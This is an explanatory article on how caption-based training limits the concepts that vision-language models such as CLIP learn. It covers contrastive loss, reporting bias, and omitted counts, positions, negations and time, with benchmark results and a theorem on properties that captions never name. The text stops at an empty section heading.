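# How the vocabulary of natural-language supervision limits which concepts a model learns to represent

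## How models learn concepts from paired text

Natural-language supervision means training a model with free text about each example instead of labels from a fixed list. The text may be a photograph's caption, a radiologist's report on a scan, or a written comment on a chatbot's answer. Such text is abundant because people write it for their own purposes, but for the same reason it leaves things out. Someone captioning a holiday photograph will name the beach and perhaps the children, but will rarely mention that a plastic chair has a cracked leg. Researchers use the term "reporting bias" for the systematic gap between what is visible and what people say about it. Whether that gap carries over to the model depends on how training turns words into a signal and on what it means for a model to have learned a concept.

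### From class lists to captions

Image-recognition systems of the 2010s mostly learned from pictures that annotators had sorted into a fixed set of categories chosen by researchers. ImageNet, the standard benchmark, has 1,000 categories. The network learned to output one category per picture, so it had no output for anything outside the set, and adding a category required new labelled pictures. In its announcement of CLIP, the model that popularised learning from paired text instead, OpenAI objected that such datasets were expensive to make and taught only a narrow set of concepts.

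Joulin and colleagues showed in 2016 that a network could learn useful features by predicting which words appeared in the titles, descriptions and hashtags of Flickr photographs. OpenAI's *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) extended this line of work to a much larger scale. Other large efforts of the time limited their supervision to 1,000 or 18,291 classes. OpenAI instead took its vocabulary from the captions in 400 million image–text pairs, which it gathered from the web using 500,000 text queries.

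CLIP dates from 2021, but its training method is still in use. *Clipstral* (2026), the technical report on a Mistral model for images, video and text, describes training with the same loss on about 7.6 billion image–text pairs. Models of this family also serve as the visual component of many chatbots that accept pictures. In *Let ViT Speak*, Fang, Lan and colleagues (2026) count CLIP and its successor SigLIP among the most widely adopted. In some newer designs, the visual component and the language model are less clearly separate, as *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) describes.

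### Contrastive training and caption writing

Contrastive training uses two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, or vector, called its embedding, and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector with the same number of entries. The training code scales both vectors to unit length and measures the similarity of a picture and a caption by their dot product, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. At each step, the code draws a batch of *B* pairs and computes the similarity of every picture with every caption. It then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarities of the true pairs relative to all the others.

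In *Clipstral*, as in CLIP, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) comes from two probabilities for each pair *i* in the batch:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\gamma s_{ii})}{\sum_{j}\exp(\gamma s_{ij})}, \qquad q_i = \frac{\exp(\gamma s_{ii})}{\sum_{j}\exp(\gamma s_{ji})}$$

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\frac{(-\log p_i) + (-\log q_i)}{2}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of picture *i* and caption *j*, measured by the dot product of their embeddings, and each sum runs over the whole batch. The learned parameter $\gamma$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for picture *i* from all the captions in the batch, and the second is the probability of picking the right picture for caption *i*. The negative logarithm turns each probability into a penalty, which is zero when the probability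 is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Suppose a batch holds three pairs, and one picture has similarity 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 and 0.1 with the other two. With $\gamma = 10$, the three exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, so the first fraction is 0.67 and the penalty is 0.41. With $\gamma = 50$, the same similarities give a probability above 0.99 and almost no penalty. A caption's words matter only to the extent that they help distinguish it from the other captions in the batch. If only one of the three pictures shows a cup, the word "cup" is enough to match that picture to its caption. Mistral's batches hold roughly 150,000 pairs, many of which are bound to resemble one another, so finer distinctions help reduce the penalty.

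Once the encoders are trained, a user can classify pictures without further training. The user writes each class name into a template such as "a photo of a cup", embeds the resulting phrases, and assigns each picture to the class whose phrase embedding is most similar to the picture's embedding. This method, called zero-shot classification, made CLIP famous.

The main alternative is to train a model to write the caption. For a caption with words $w_1, \dots, w_L$ and a picture $x$, the loss is

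$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{L}\log P(w_k \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{k-1})$$

so that the model pays a penalty for every word it failed to expect, given the picture and the words before it. No other captions enter into the comparison. Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*, trained both kinds of model on the same data with matched computing power. The caption writers lagged at zero-shot classification, by a margin that shrank with scale, but did better on tests where a caption differs from a decoy only in word order or in which attribute goes with which object. The researchers also point to an unevenness in the caption-writing loss: a model can guess late words largely from early ones, so the early words probably teach the image encoder more. When they made the model predict all the words at once, from the picture alone, on three quarters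 of the examples, classification improved. Neither loss has a term for a word that the caption does not contain.

Recent models are often trained on a mix of these objectives. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) trained *SigLIP 2* to judge separately whether each possible pairing of picture and caption matches, instead of choosing among captions, and also to write captions. For the last fifth of training, they added image-only self-supervision, in which an encoder learns from pictures without text, for example by predicting the features of hidden patches. At the same model size and image resolution, SigLIP 2 correctly classifies 78.2 per cent of ImageNet pictures without task-specific training, against 68.3 per cent for the original CLIP. The data and objectives both changed, so the gain cannot be attributed to any single factor. An encoder trained on this mix can learn things about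 pictures that no caption describes.

### What it means to represent a concept

A model that has no word for chipped cups may still treat them differently from whole ones, and it is not obvious whether that counts as having the concept. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) define a feature as any property one can compute from the input, and its representation as the part of the network's internal activity one can predict from the feature's value. They note that most philosophical accounts also require the activity to play a causal role in what the system does. In practice, researchers use three different tests for whether a model has a concept.

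In a probe test, the researcher freezes the embeddings and trains a linear probe on them. The probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. If it can tell chipped cups from whole ones in new pictures, the embeddings contain information about whether a cup is chipped. In a name test, the researcher checks whether the model can match pictures to the right words, as in zero-shot classification with "a chipped cup" and "an undamaged cup". In a similarity test, the researcher checks whether the embeddings of two pictures are closer together because both show something chipped.

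Suppose a photograph of a chipped blue cup has the caption "my favourite cup", and each embedding has three numbers, standing for cup, plate and chip (ignoring colour). The chipped cup gets (1, 0, 0.1), an undamaged cup (1, 0, −0.1) and a chipped plate (0, 1, 0.1). A probe that reads the sign of the last number detects every chip, so the concept passes the probe test. After scaling to length one, however, the chipped cup has similarity 0.98 with the undamaged cup and only 0.01 with the chipped plate, so chips hardly affect which pictures count as alike. If no caption in the collection mentioned a chip, the text encoder was never trained to connect the word with the third number, and may place "a chipped cup" at (1, 0, 0), the same as "a cup". Both cups then match the phrase "a chipped cup" equally well, so the concept fails the name test.

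The caption also leaves out "blue", but the model can learn the colour from the many other captions on the web that contain the word. Leaving a word out of one caption hinders learning only if the rest of the collection leaves it out too.

Real models show the same split between tests. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, used synthetic scenes with two objects to test whether CLIP represents which attribute, such as a colour, belongs to which object. Linear probes on CLIP's image embeddings were correct in 95 to 99 per cent of cases, including for combinations absent from the probes' training data. When CLIP had to match the image to either the correct caption or one with the attributes swapped, it was correct in only 50 to 56 per cent of cases, where guessing gives 50. A linear transformation of the text embeddings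 improved the matching, which is good evidence that the image encoder already captured the information and that the connection to language was at fault. OpenAI's results for CLIP also show a gap on ordinary benchmarks, where zero-shot accuracy was mostly 10 to 25 points below that of fully supervised linear classifiers.

Of the three tests, the probe is the most lenient measure of recognition. The embedding of a name is itself a set of weights for a linear classifier, so if a name picks out the right pictures, some probe can too. But a successful probe does not show that the text taught the model anything. Lampinen and colleagues could read one simple feature from an untrained network with at least 98 per cent accuracy. Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, found a weaker version of this in photographs.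 They measured the share of unrelated concepts that lie as close to a category such as "dog" as its own least typical members do. In raw pixels the share was 27 per cent, compared with 51 per cent when they shuffled the category tree. In a trained CLIP it was 3 per cent. The pixels therefore already reflected some of the category structure, and training strengthened it.

The similarity test also cannot replace the others. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) measured how much more similar the embeddings of two pictures are when the pictures share an object than when they don't. From this they subtracted the same measure for attributes such as colour or material. The result was positive for most of the 98 models they examined, so objects affect similarity more than attributes do. Yet models with a smaller bias towards objects did not tend to recognise attributes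 better. In the experiments of Lampinen and colleagues, features that a network computed perfectly on new data still accounted for very unequal shares of its internal activity. A feature present in 10 per cent of the examples accounted for less than an equally difficult one present in 50 per cent.

Which test matters depends on the use. Someone who will train a classifier on labelled scans needs the embedding to contain the relevant information, while someone who searches a photo archive by typing words needs the model to match those words to the right photos. Models can also fail for reasons other than missing words. On a new benchmark of small details in large photographs, every encoder that Mistral's researchers tested scored within 10 points of chance on the full images. Low effective resolution could explain that result as well as captions that omit such details.

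### Gaps in the text

Captions can provide poor supervision for a concept in several ways. They may never name it, as with the chip in the invented collection. They may name it occasionally, so the model gets some examples of the word but also many pictures where the thing is visible and the word is absent. Or they may use a broader or wrong word instead.

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, include omission and misnaming in a mathematical model of how captions are produced. They call omission "selection bias" and misnaming "perturbation bias". In their example, a picture shows a large black cat and the text describes a red cat, so the text omits the size, gets the colour wrong and conveys only the shape correctly.

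Broad captions cause a subtler problem because they are true. A photograph of a labrador may be captioned "labrador", "dog" or "animal". In Nguyen and colleagues' analysis, training pulls the embedding of "dog" towards the average of all the pictures paired with that word, including both labradors and corgis. If every owner wrote "dog", no pictures would be paired with the word "labrador", however many labradors the collection held. Words with more than one meaning also cause trouble. OpenAI's researchers gave the examples of "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine, and "boxer", which means a breed in a dog dataset but an athlete in most other text.

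### Concept frequency and mention rate

Two easily confused quantities help to describe these gaps. Concept frequency is the number of training pairs in which a concept occurs. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, count it in the captions, in the images, and in pairs where both the image and the caption contain the concept. Mention rate is the probability that the text names a concept, given that the concept is present in the example. It is the number of pairs where both the image and the caption contain the concept, divided by the number of images that show it.

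Imagine a collection of one million captioned photographs:

| Concept | Photographs that show it | Of these, captions that name it | Mention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangolin | 200 | 200 | 1.00 |
| Labrador | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.20 |
| Something wooden | 200,000 | 2,000 | 0.01 |

Pangolins are rare, but people who photograph one always mention it in the caption. Wood appears in a fifth of pictures, but captions mention it in only one of every hundred of those. Captions still contain "wooden" ten times as often as "pangolin", so a count of words alone would rank wood as the better-taught concept. Some captions identify labradors by breed, but another 4,000 labradors are described only as dogs.

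Schrodi and colleagues found that captions in LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion image-caption pairs, mention attributes more often than objects overall. Contrastive models still favour objects, so total word counts cannot explain the preference. The researchers propose that the mention rate explains it, since people nearly always name the main object in a picture but only a few of its many attributes.

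Captions are easy to search for a concept, but counting it in images requires a way to recognise it. Udandarao and colleagues used an automatic tagging model and found that concepts often appear in an image but not in its caption, or the reverse. When the tagger misses a concept, its image count is too low, which makes its mention rate look higher than it is. Their list of 4,029 concepts also comes from the class names, captions and prompts of existing test sets, so the count omits any property those sources don't name.

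## What people leave out when they describe images

### Reporting bias in text

Long before CLIP, researchers found that ordinary text rarely mentions some common things. From the early 2000s, several groups used programs to extract common knowledge from large amounts of text, assuming that a claim that appears often is probably true or typical. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, compared such counts with known facts and found large distortions. Their program extracted the claim that a person may have eyes almost a million times, but the claim that a person may have a spleen fewer than 1,600 times. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" occurred almost four times as often as "breathed". The web text also mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and more than 100,000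 motorcycle crashes in 2006.

According to Gordon and Van Durme, people leave out what their audience already knows or can infer, and they write about what interests them. A writer may well mention that a man has one leg, but not that he has two. Writers also leave out unusual facts that are trivial, such as a scratch on someone's left arm. The bias varies with the kind of writing, so a sports page and a business paper over-report different things. Some knowledge is hardly ever written down, such as the fact that a solid object keeps its shape.

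However, people rarely leave something out completely. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and "the tree had no branches" suggests that trees usually have them. A model that learns from how people use words, instead of counting explicit statements, might pick up some of this. Shwartz and Choi, in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that language models estimate the plausibility of common but unspoken actions and properties more accurately than the bias in their training text would suggest. But the same models overestimated very rare events, which made the existing distortion worse.

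### Why captions omit counts, positions, absences and events

The standard explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that people in conversation cooperate by following four unspoken maxims: speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs and no more (quantity), say only what they have grounds for (quality), keep to the matter at hand (relevance), and be brief and unambiguous (manner). *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) applies these maxims to captions and predicts that writers will tend to omit four kinds of information.

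People often leave out exact numbers. Someone who writes "six cats" has to count them, and few readers care whether there were six or seven, so "a group of cats" will do. People also often leave out position. "A cat left of a dog" is accurate, but it suggests that the arrangement matters, and it leaves unclear whose left the writer means. When people do mention position, they usually place the smaller, more movable thing relative to the larger one, so "a poster above a bed" is more natural than "a bed under a poster".

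People rarely mention what is absent from an image, because the list would be endless. Someone describing a picture of a cat and a dog would need a special reason to say that it contains no parrots. People also tend to leave out what happened before or after the picture, because it is either too obvious or too uncertain to mention. If a boy has just thrown a ball, everyone knows it will fall, but they can only guess whether he will catch it.

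It isn't always clear which maxim applies. Kamath and colleagues treat undue emphasis on the cat as a breach of quality, which stretches a maxim about truthfulness. Their predictions depend more on a related idea from linguistics, the "question under discussion", which is the question a speaker thinks they are answering. A caption writer usually has no particular reader in mind and is only answering "what is this a picture of?". If the same writer were told that the family had just adopted the cat, the caption would probably change.

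### Separating presence from mention

Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, put the problem into a formula. For a given concept and picture $I$, let $z = 1$ if the concept is present and $y = 1$ if the annotator mentions it. Then

$$P(y=1\mid I) = P(z=1\mid I)\,P(y=1\mid z=1, I) + P(z=0\mid I)\,P(y=1\mid z=0, I)$$

The last term accounts for people mentioning things that the picture does not show. If that never happens, the chance that someone mentions a concept is the chance that it is present times the chance that they mention it when it is present. The second factor is the mention rate, which can now differ from picture to picture.

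Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose that 95 per cent of photographed bananas are yellow and people call them yellow 5 per cent of the time, while the other 5 per cent are green and people call them green 60 per cent of the time. Out of 10,000 photographs:

| Colour | Photographs | Mention rate | Captions that name the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 9,500 | 0.05 | 475 |
| Green | 500 | 0.60 | 300 |

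Of the 775 captions that name a colour, 475 contain "yellow", so someone who read only the captions might conclude that about 61 per cent of bananas are yellow. A model that also sees the pictures has an advantage, but it still learns what people write about bananas. For a picture of a yellow banana, its best estimate of the probability that the caption contains "yellow" is 5 per cent, because that is how often such captions contain the word.

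Misra and colleagues measured real omissions using COCO, a collection of photographs with crowdsourced captions and separate labels for the objects in each picture. They compared the captions with the labels for 73 kinds of object. The captions mentioned the least-mentioned kind in only about half of the pictures that showed it, and for many kinds most of the missed objects were small or medium-sized. The 73 kinds are concrete, nameable things, so one would expect captions to mention them often.

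The researchers then trained a network using only the captions, with two outputs for each word, one for the probability that the concept is present and one for the probability that a person would mention it if it were. Captions alone reveal only the product of these two probabilities. A 5 per cent chance of a mention could mean that a concept is certainly present but rarely named, or that it is rarely present but always named when it is. The researchers therefore had to start with an assumption, and for the first half of training they treated presence and mention as the same thing. After that, they allowed the two to differ.

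This recovered part of what people had left out of the captions. On the 73 kinds of object, an ordinary classifier trained on captions scored 63.7 out of 100 for ranking pictures with the object above pictures without it. The new network's presence output scored 66.8, and a network trained on the true object labels scored 76.3, so the method closed about a quarter of the gap. Most of the benefit disappeared when each word had a single mention rate instead of one that could vary with the picture. People tend not to mention the fence at a football match, for example, but they do mention one between a bear and a person.

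The banana example exaggerates the harm in one respect, because a model can learn "yellow" from other captions, as with "blue" in the chipped cup example. Kamath and colleagues set such cases aside for this reason. Black shoes and a black horse share a visible colour, but "before a game" and "before an exam" share almost nothing that a camera records, so learning one phrase helps little with the other. The argument is strongest for time and weaker for a relation like "under", which looks much the same for many pairs of objects.

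### How often captions contain the four kinds of information

Kamath and colleagues tested their predictions on four datasets. LAION-2B consists of web captions that people wrote without instructions. Paid annotators wrote COCO's captions. The other two are the training data for LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo, chatbots that accept images. GPT-4 wrote much of the LLaVA data, and the Molmo data includes PixMo, a set of long descriptions that people gave out loud.

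The researchers searched each collection for keywords: "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of" for position, the numbers from two to ten, "not" and "n't" for negation, and "before" and "after" for time. Many hits were irrelevant, such as "jeans under $25", so they read 100 hits of each kind in each collection and scaled the totals down accordingly. In the table, the first number is the percentage of texts with a keyword and the second is the estimate after checking by hand.

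| Information | LAION-2B | COCO | LLaVA-1.5 | Molmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.3 → 0.1 | 3.7 → 3.7 | 5.8 → 4.7 | 3.3 → 2.2 |
| Counting | 8.8 → 1.7 | 10.8 → 10.4 | 12.4 → 6.0 | 28.8 → 16.8 |
| Negation | 0.8 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 5.2 → 1.4 | 6.0 → 3.2 |
| Before/after | 0.9 → 0.2 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 1.7 → 0.6 | 2.9 → 0.3 |

For comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2 per cent of LAION captions. Still, 0.1 per cent of two billion captions is two million, and these counts don't show whether a model needs more. The word list is also narrow, with no "behind" or "between", and the researchers dropped "on" because it mostly appeared in phrases like "on sale".

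These figures are the share of all texts that mention a concept, not how often people mention it when the picture shows it. The difference hardly matters for position, since almost any picture with two objects could support a statement about where they are. It matters more for counting, because few pictures in a COCO sample that Kamath and colleagues examined showed more than two of anything, so large numbers are rare in the photographs as well as in the captions.

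### What the models got wrong

A model might still learn a skill from rare examples, so the researchers tested each skill directly. All four tests involve identifying the right description of a picture, and people got essentially every item right. The position test has 412 pictures of two household objects, one on, under, left of or right of the other. The counting test has 507 pictures with between two and ten of something. The negation test has 800 pictures, each with four captions of the form "a photo of a car that is not red", only one of which is true. The time test has 200 items about whether a picture shows the moment before or after an event.

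The table gives a selection of the scores, as percentages. The CLIP models here are OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of OpenAI's system.

| Model | Position | Counting | Negation | Before/after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 58.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 with translated captions | 27.4 | 23.3 | 15.5 | 51.5 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 (larger) | 26.0 | 60.0 | 13.2 | 59.0 |
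| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 98.3 | 85.8 | 56.1 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |

CLIP scores well below chance on negation, so its errors must be systematic. Suppose a picture shows a red, shiny, parked car, and four captions say, respectively, that it is not red, not shiny, not parked and not wooden. Only the last is true. A model that ignores "not" compares the picture with "red", "shiny", "parked" and "wooden". "Wooden" fits worst, so the model picks one of the wrong captions. Such a model fails more often as it gets better at recognising attributes. Kamath and colleagues found this pattern in CLIP's individual answers, where it got a negated attribute right mainly when it got the plain attribute wrong. GPT-4o also scored slightly below chance on the negation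 test, although it did very well on the other three tests.

Counting is the exception among CLIP's results, and it is also the most common of the four skills in LAION. But the pictures used to test counting originally came from LAION, so the CLIP models may have seen them in training. The researchers shortened the captions to a number and a noun to reduce that advantage, but this doesn't remove any advantage from having seen the pictures.

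### More data and more languages

Kamath and colleagues found that larger models and more data did little to improve these skills. They compared 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes, trained on 80 million, 400 million or two billion image-text pairs. As computing power increased, errors on ImageNet fell steeply, but errors on position and time did not fall at all. Negation improved very slightly, with about 87 per cent of answers still wrong, and counting improved so slowly that reaching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computing power.

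These curves are good evidence against collecting more of the same captions, but weaker evidence about scale in general. Every model in the comparison was trained contrastively on LAION, and a larger LAION has the same gaps. Among the chatbots, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scored 61.7 on position and the 7-billion-parameter version scored 37.6, although size made little difference to its other scores. The researchers also acknowledge that such curves can fail when extended far beyond the data.

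Another hope was that speakers of other languages would mention what English speakers leave out. Earlier work had found that speakers of different languages describe different features of the same picture, and that adding captions translated into English improved CLIP's classification. On the four tests, the model with translated captions did worse on everything except negation, where it was still far below chance. Kamath and colleagues conclude that all speakers omit these things, but the result doesn't establish that, since nobody counted the omissions in each language. The 20-point fall on the counting test also suggests that the two models differ in more than the languages of their captions.

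### Asking annotators for what they omit

If writers leave out counts and absences because no one has asked about them, asking should help, and existing collections suggest that it does. COCO's annotators were told not to describe what might have happened in the past or might happen in the future, and their captions contain even less about time than LAION's. Annotators for PixMo, Molmo's training data, were asked for counts and positions, and their descriptions contain the most counting. GPT-4 was given similar instructions for LLaVA, but it often gave the wrong number or wrote "left" for "right", so checking by hand halved LLaVA's figure for counting.

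Those collections also contain different pictures, so Kamath and colleagues ran a controlled study. They paid annotators to caption the same 100 COCO pictures under one of four sets of instructions: COCO's, LLaVA's, PixMo's, or a new set that asked for all four kinds of information. The table shows how many of the 100 captions contained each kind.

| Information | COCO's instructions | LLaVA's | PixMo's | New |
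|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Counting | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Before/after | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

People can evidently describe absences and events when asked. Annotators mostly described only what they were asked to describe. They also made fewer statements about position under the new instructions than under PixMo's, perhaps because they had to think about four things and gave less attention to each.

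Longer captions did not have the same effect. The researchers asked for at least 50 words instead of 8, kept COCO's other instructions unchanged, and collected captions for 50 of the pictures. Ten captions mentioned a position and 25 a count, roughly double the earlier rates. None contained a negation or anything about before or after. Writers with more space add more of the details that seem worth mentioning, but these still don't include what is absent from the picture.

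Showing that such captions produce a better model is harder. The researchers could not collect enough of them for training, so they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 13B, an already trained model, on about 26,000 examples. They added counting questions from an existing dataset until counting data made up 39 per cent of the examples, the same share that their instructions had produced. Accuracy on the counting test rose from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent. A control model, fine-tuned on the same number of examples but with only 6.9 per cent counting data, reached 50.7 per cent.

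The gain over the control is 3.7 points, or about 19 of the 507 questions. The added data was also better for teaching counting than the captions would have been, because it had 1,000 examples for each number from two to ten, while most of the counts annotators wrote in the study were twos. The experiment shows that LLaVA can learn to count somewhat better from more counting data, but it does not test the captions themselves.

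### How strong the link to training data is

The remaining evidence is a correlation between what a collection contains and how well its models score, and the correlation is uneven. Molmo's data has more counting and negation than LLaVA's, and Molmo is better at both. But Molmo is also better at position and time, even though LLaVA's data has about twice as much of each. For position, this is probably because PixMo includes the coordinates of objects, which a word search cannot find. The larger versions of CLIP are another exception. They count better than LLaVA-1.5 despite training on a collection with a far smaller share of counting, although the origin of the test pictures may explain that.

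The models also differ in ways unrelated to captions. LLaVA and Molmo each contain a language model that had already been trained on ordinary text, where "not" and "before" are common words. Kamath and colleagues observe that when a web caption does include a count or a position, the rest of the caption is usually enough to identify the picture, so contrastive training can succeed without the extra detail. Low scores for CLIP could therefore come from the captions, the training method or both. The controlled study is firmer evidence than the scores, but it concerns what people write, so applying it to a model's behaviour requires a further inference.

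### Where current models stand

All of these models are old. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent evidence. It tested 18 current models on 544 questions that people find easy, 316 of them with pictures. The best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. About 73 per cent of all wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31 per cent of the total, and miscounts 23 per cent.

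Two of the four weak points from the older study still stand out in models that are far more capable overall. Averaged over the 18 models, a higher reasoning setting raised reliability by only 1.9 points on counting objects, compared with 13.1 points on spatial reasoning and 29.7 points on logical deduction. A model counts as reliable on a group of four related questions only if it answers every question correctly in all four tries. People did best on visual questions, where the models did worst, and worst on mathematical and algorithmic ones.

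It is too early to blame captions for these errors. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the mix of errors is weak evidence about everyday use. They also used another AI model to sort the errors into types. The failures don't look like those of a system that lacks the concept. Nearly every model solved at least one question in almost every group, and failing one question only weakly predicted failing closely related ones. More than half of the counting errors were near misses, typically off by one. CLIP's answers on negation were wrong in a consistent direction, whereas these models seem able to count but do it unreliably.

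The benchmark has no category for what happened before or after a picture, but an example from Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It shows a painted landscape and asks from which side a traveller with two dogs entered the scene. The path leads back to the bottom edge, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each chose the lower left on all three attempts. Elorian picked the example to illustrate a weakness, so it does not show how common such errors are.

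The leading developers do not publish their training data, so both the progress and the remaining errors have several possible explanations. Better scores on position could come from captions that describe position, whether written by people or machines, or from coordinates, larger models or later stages of training. The remaining miscounts could come from captions that rarely give numbers, or from an image encoder that blurs overlapping objects. Qwen2-VL reached 98.3 per cent on the position test with only 7 billion parameters, so a high score did not require a very large model. Without a full account of its training data, outsiders cannot tell whether descriptions of position raised its score.

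## Why contrastive training drops what captions omit

Contrastive training improves an image encoder only in ways that help it match pictures with captions. If captions rarely mention a property, representing that property rarely helps. A short calculation shows how small the benefit becomes, and a theorem covers the case where no caption mentions the property. Real models still keep some information that captions almost never contain, so the theory only partly describes them.

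### How much a rarely named property is worth

Each photograph in a hypothetical collection shows a cup or a plate, either red or blue, with all four combinations equally common. Every caption includes the shape, and it includes the colour with probability $q$, whichever colour it is. One picture of a red cup may have the caption "a cup" and another "a red cup".

Picking out one of four equally likely kinds of picture takes two bits of information, the equivalent of two yes-or-no answers. The caption "a cup" leaves two possibilities, so it supplies one bit. "A red cup" leaves only one possibility, so it supplies two. On average, a caption supplies

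$$(1-q)\times 1 + q\times 2 = 1+q \ \text{bits.}$$

The training objective rewards an image embedding for the information it shares with the caption. An embedding that records only the shape shares one bit. An embedding that records only the colour shares $q$ bits, because the caption determines the colour in a fraction $q$ of cases and gives no information about it in the rest.

A textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), gives the inequality that connects this count to the loss. Let $I$ be the mutual information between the image and text embeddings, which is the amount that each reveals about the other. For batches of $B$ pairs,

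$$I \ \ge\ \log B - \text{loss}.$$

The embeddings cannot share more information than the pictures and captions do, so the loss cannot fall below $\log B$ minus the information in the captions. The loss uses natural logarithms, so each bit of information in the captions lowers this bound by about 0.69.

In an example batch of 1,000 image-caption pairs, about 500 captions mention a cup. A model that represents only shape can give the right caption for a cup a probability of about 1/500, which gives a penalty of ln 500, or 6.21. A model that also represents colour can double that probability to 1/250, but only when the caption names the colour. If captions name the colour 5 per cent of the time, the average penalty falls from 6.21 to 6.18.

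| What the image embedding records | Bits shared with the caption | Lowest average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 6.91 |
| Colour only | 0.05 | 6.87 |
| Shape only | 1 | 6.21 |
| Both | 1.05 | 6.18 |

Recording shape helps twenty times as much as recording colour here, although the two are equally visible. The encoder still does best by recording both, so the calculation predicts a weak incentive to learn colour for any $q$ above zero. But an encoder with limited capacity or training time gains more from learning shape.

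The example simplifies by assuming that captions are never wrong and that an object's colour does not affect whether a caption mentions that colour. In the earlier banana example, people mentioned green more often than yellow, so a caption that says only "a banana" is weak evidence that the banana is yellow. Real properties also tend to occur together, and some have many more than two values. The calculation gives the lowest loss that any encoder could reach, which actual training may not achieve.

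### The theorem for properties that captions never name

Cai and colleagues proved a result for the case where $q$ is zero, treating a picture as a function of properties such as shape, size and colour, plus visual details such as camera noise. A caption is a function of some of those properties, plus details of writing style. It always omits some properties (selection bias) and sometimes gives others a random value (perturbation bias). The picture contains every property, so any property missing from the embedding was lost in training.

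The theorem does not use CLIP's loss. It uses a simpler objective that stands in for it:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-g(t)\rVert \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(f(x)) + H(g(t))\big)$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $t$ is its caption, and $f$ and $g$ are the two encoders. Training is designed to reduce the first term, which is the average distance between a picture's embedding and its caption's embedding, and to increase the entropy $H$, which measures how evenly the embeddings spread out. The embeddings have exactly as many dimensions as there are properties that captions name without error.

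According to the theorem, any pair of encoders that reaches the lowest possible value of this objective produces embeddings that depend only on the properties captions both include and report correctly. The theorem concerns properties that vary continuously, but the cups illustrate why it holds. If no caption names a colour, "a cup" can accompany a red cup or a blue one. At the optimum, each picture has the same embedding as its caption, so the red cup and the blue cup must share an embedding. Similarly, if captions sometimes call a red cup blue, "a red cup" and "a blue cup" can both accompany the same picture, so those two captions must share an embedding. The entropy term keeps the encoders from discarding everything, because embeddings can fill all their dimensions evenly only if they vary with every reliably named property.

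An earlier version of the paper claimed that one could fully recover the reliably named properties from an optimal embedding. The researchers have since constructed a counterexample in which two widely separated values of a property produce the same embedding. The revised version claims only local recovery, meaning that a small change in a reliably named property almost always changes the embedding. The other half of the theorem, which excludes omitted and corrupted properties, still holds.

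The theorem also explains why more data of the same kind would not help. The best encoders depend on how captions relate to pictures, and a larger sample of the same captions only gives a more precise estimate of that relation. A billion captions that never name a colour supply no more information about colour than a thousand do. This fits the earlier finding that larger versions of LAION did not improve how well CLIP handles position or time, but does not fully explain it, because a small share of LAION's captions do mention position and time. When $q$ is small but above zero, a larger collection contains more examples of the word, and experiments on concept frequency are needed to find how many a model needs.

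The theorem does not match CLIP exactly, because it assumes that captions always omit the same properties, whereas real writers mention a colour in some captions and not in others. The theorem therefore does not cover the example with $1+q$ bits, and Cai and colleagues leave random omission to future work.

The other gap is in the objective. The researchers show that CLIP's loss approaches a different expression as batches grow, and that the best encoders for one need not be the best for the other. The difference matters most when captions contain mistakes. Under the theorem, an optimal embedding excludes colour if captions get it wrong even occasionally. But if one caption in a hundred swapped red and blue, captions would still supply 0.92 of the one bit of information that colour carries, and a loss that rewards shared information would favour keeping it.

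### Tests with known properties

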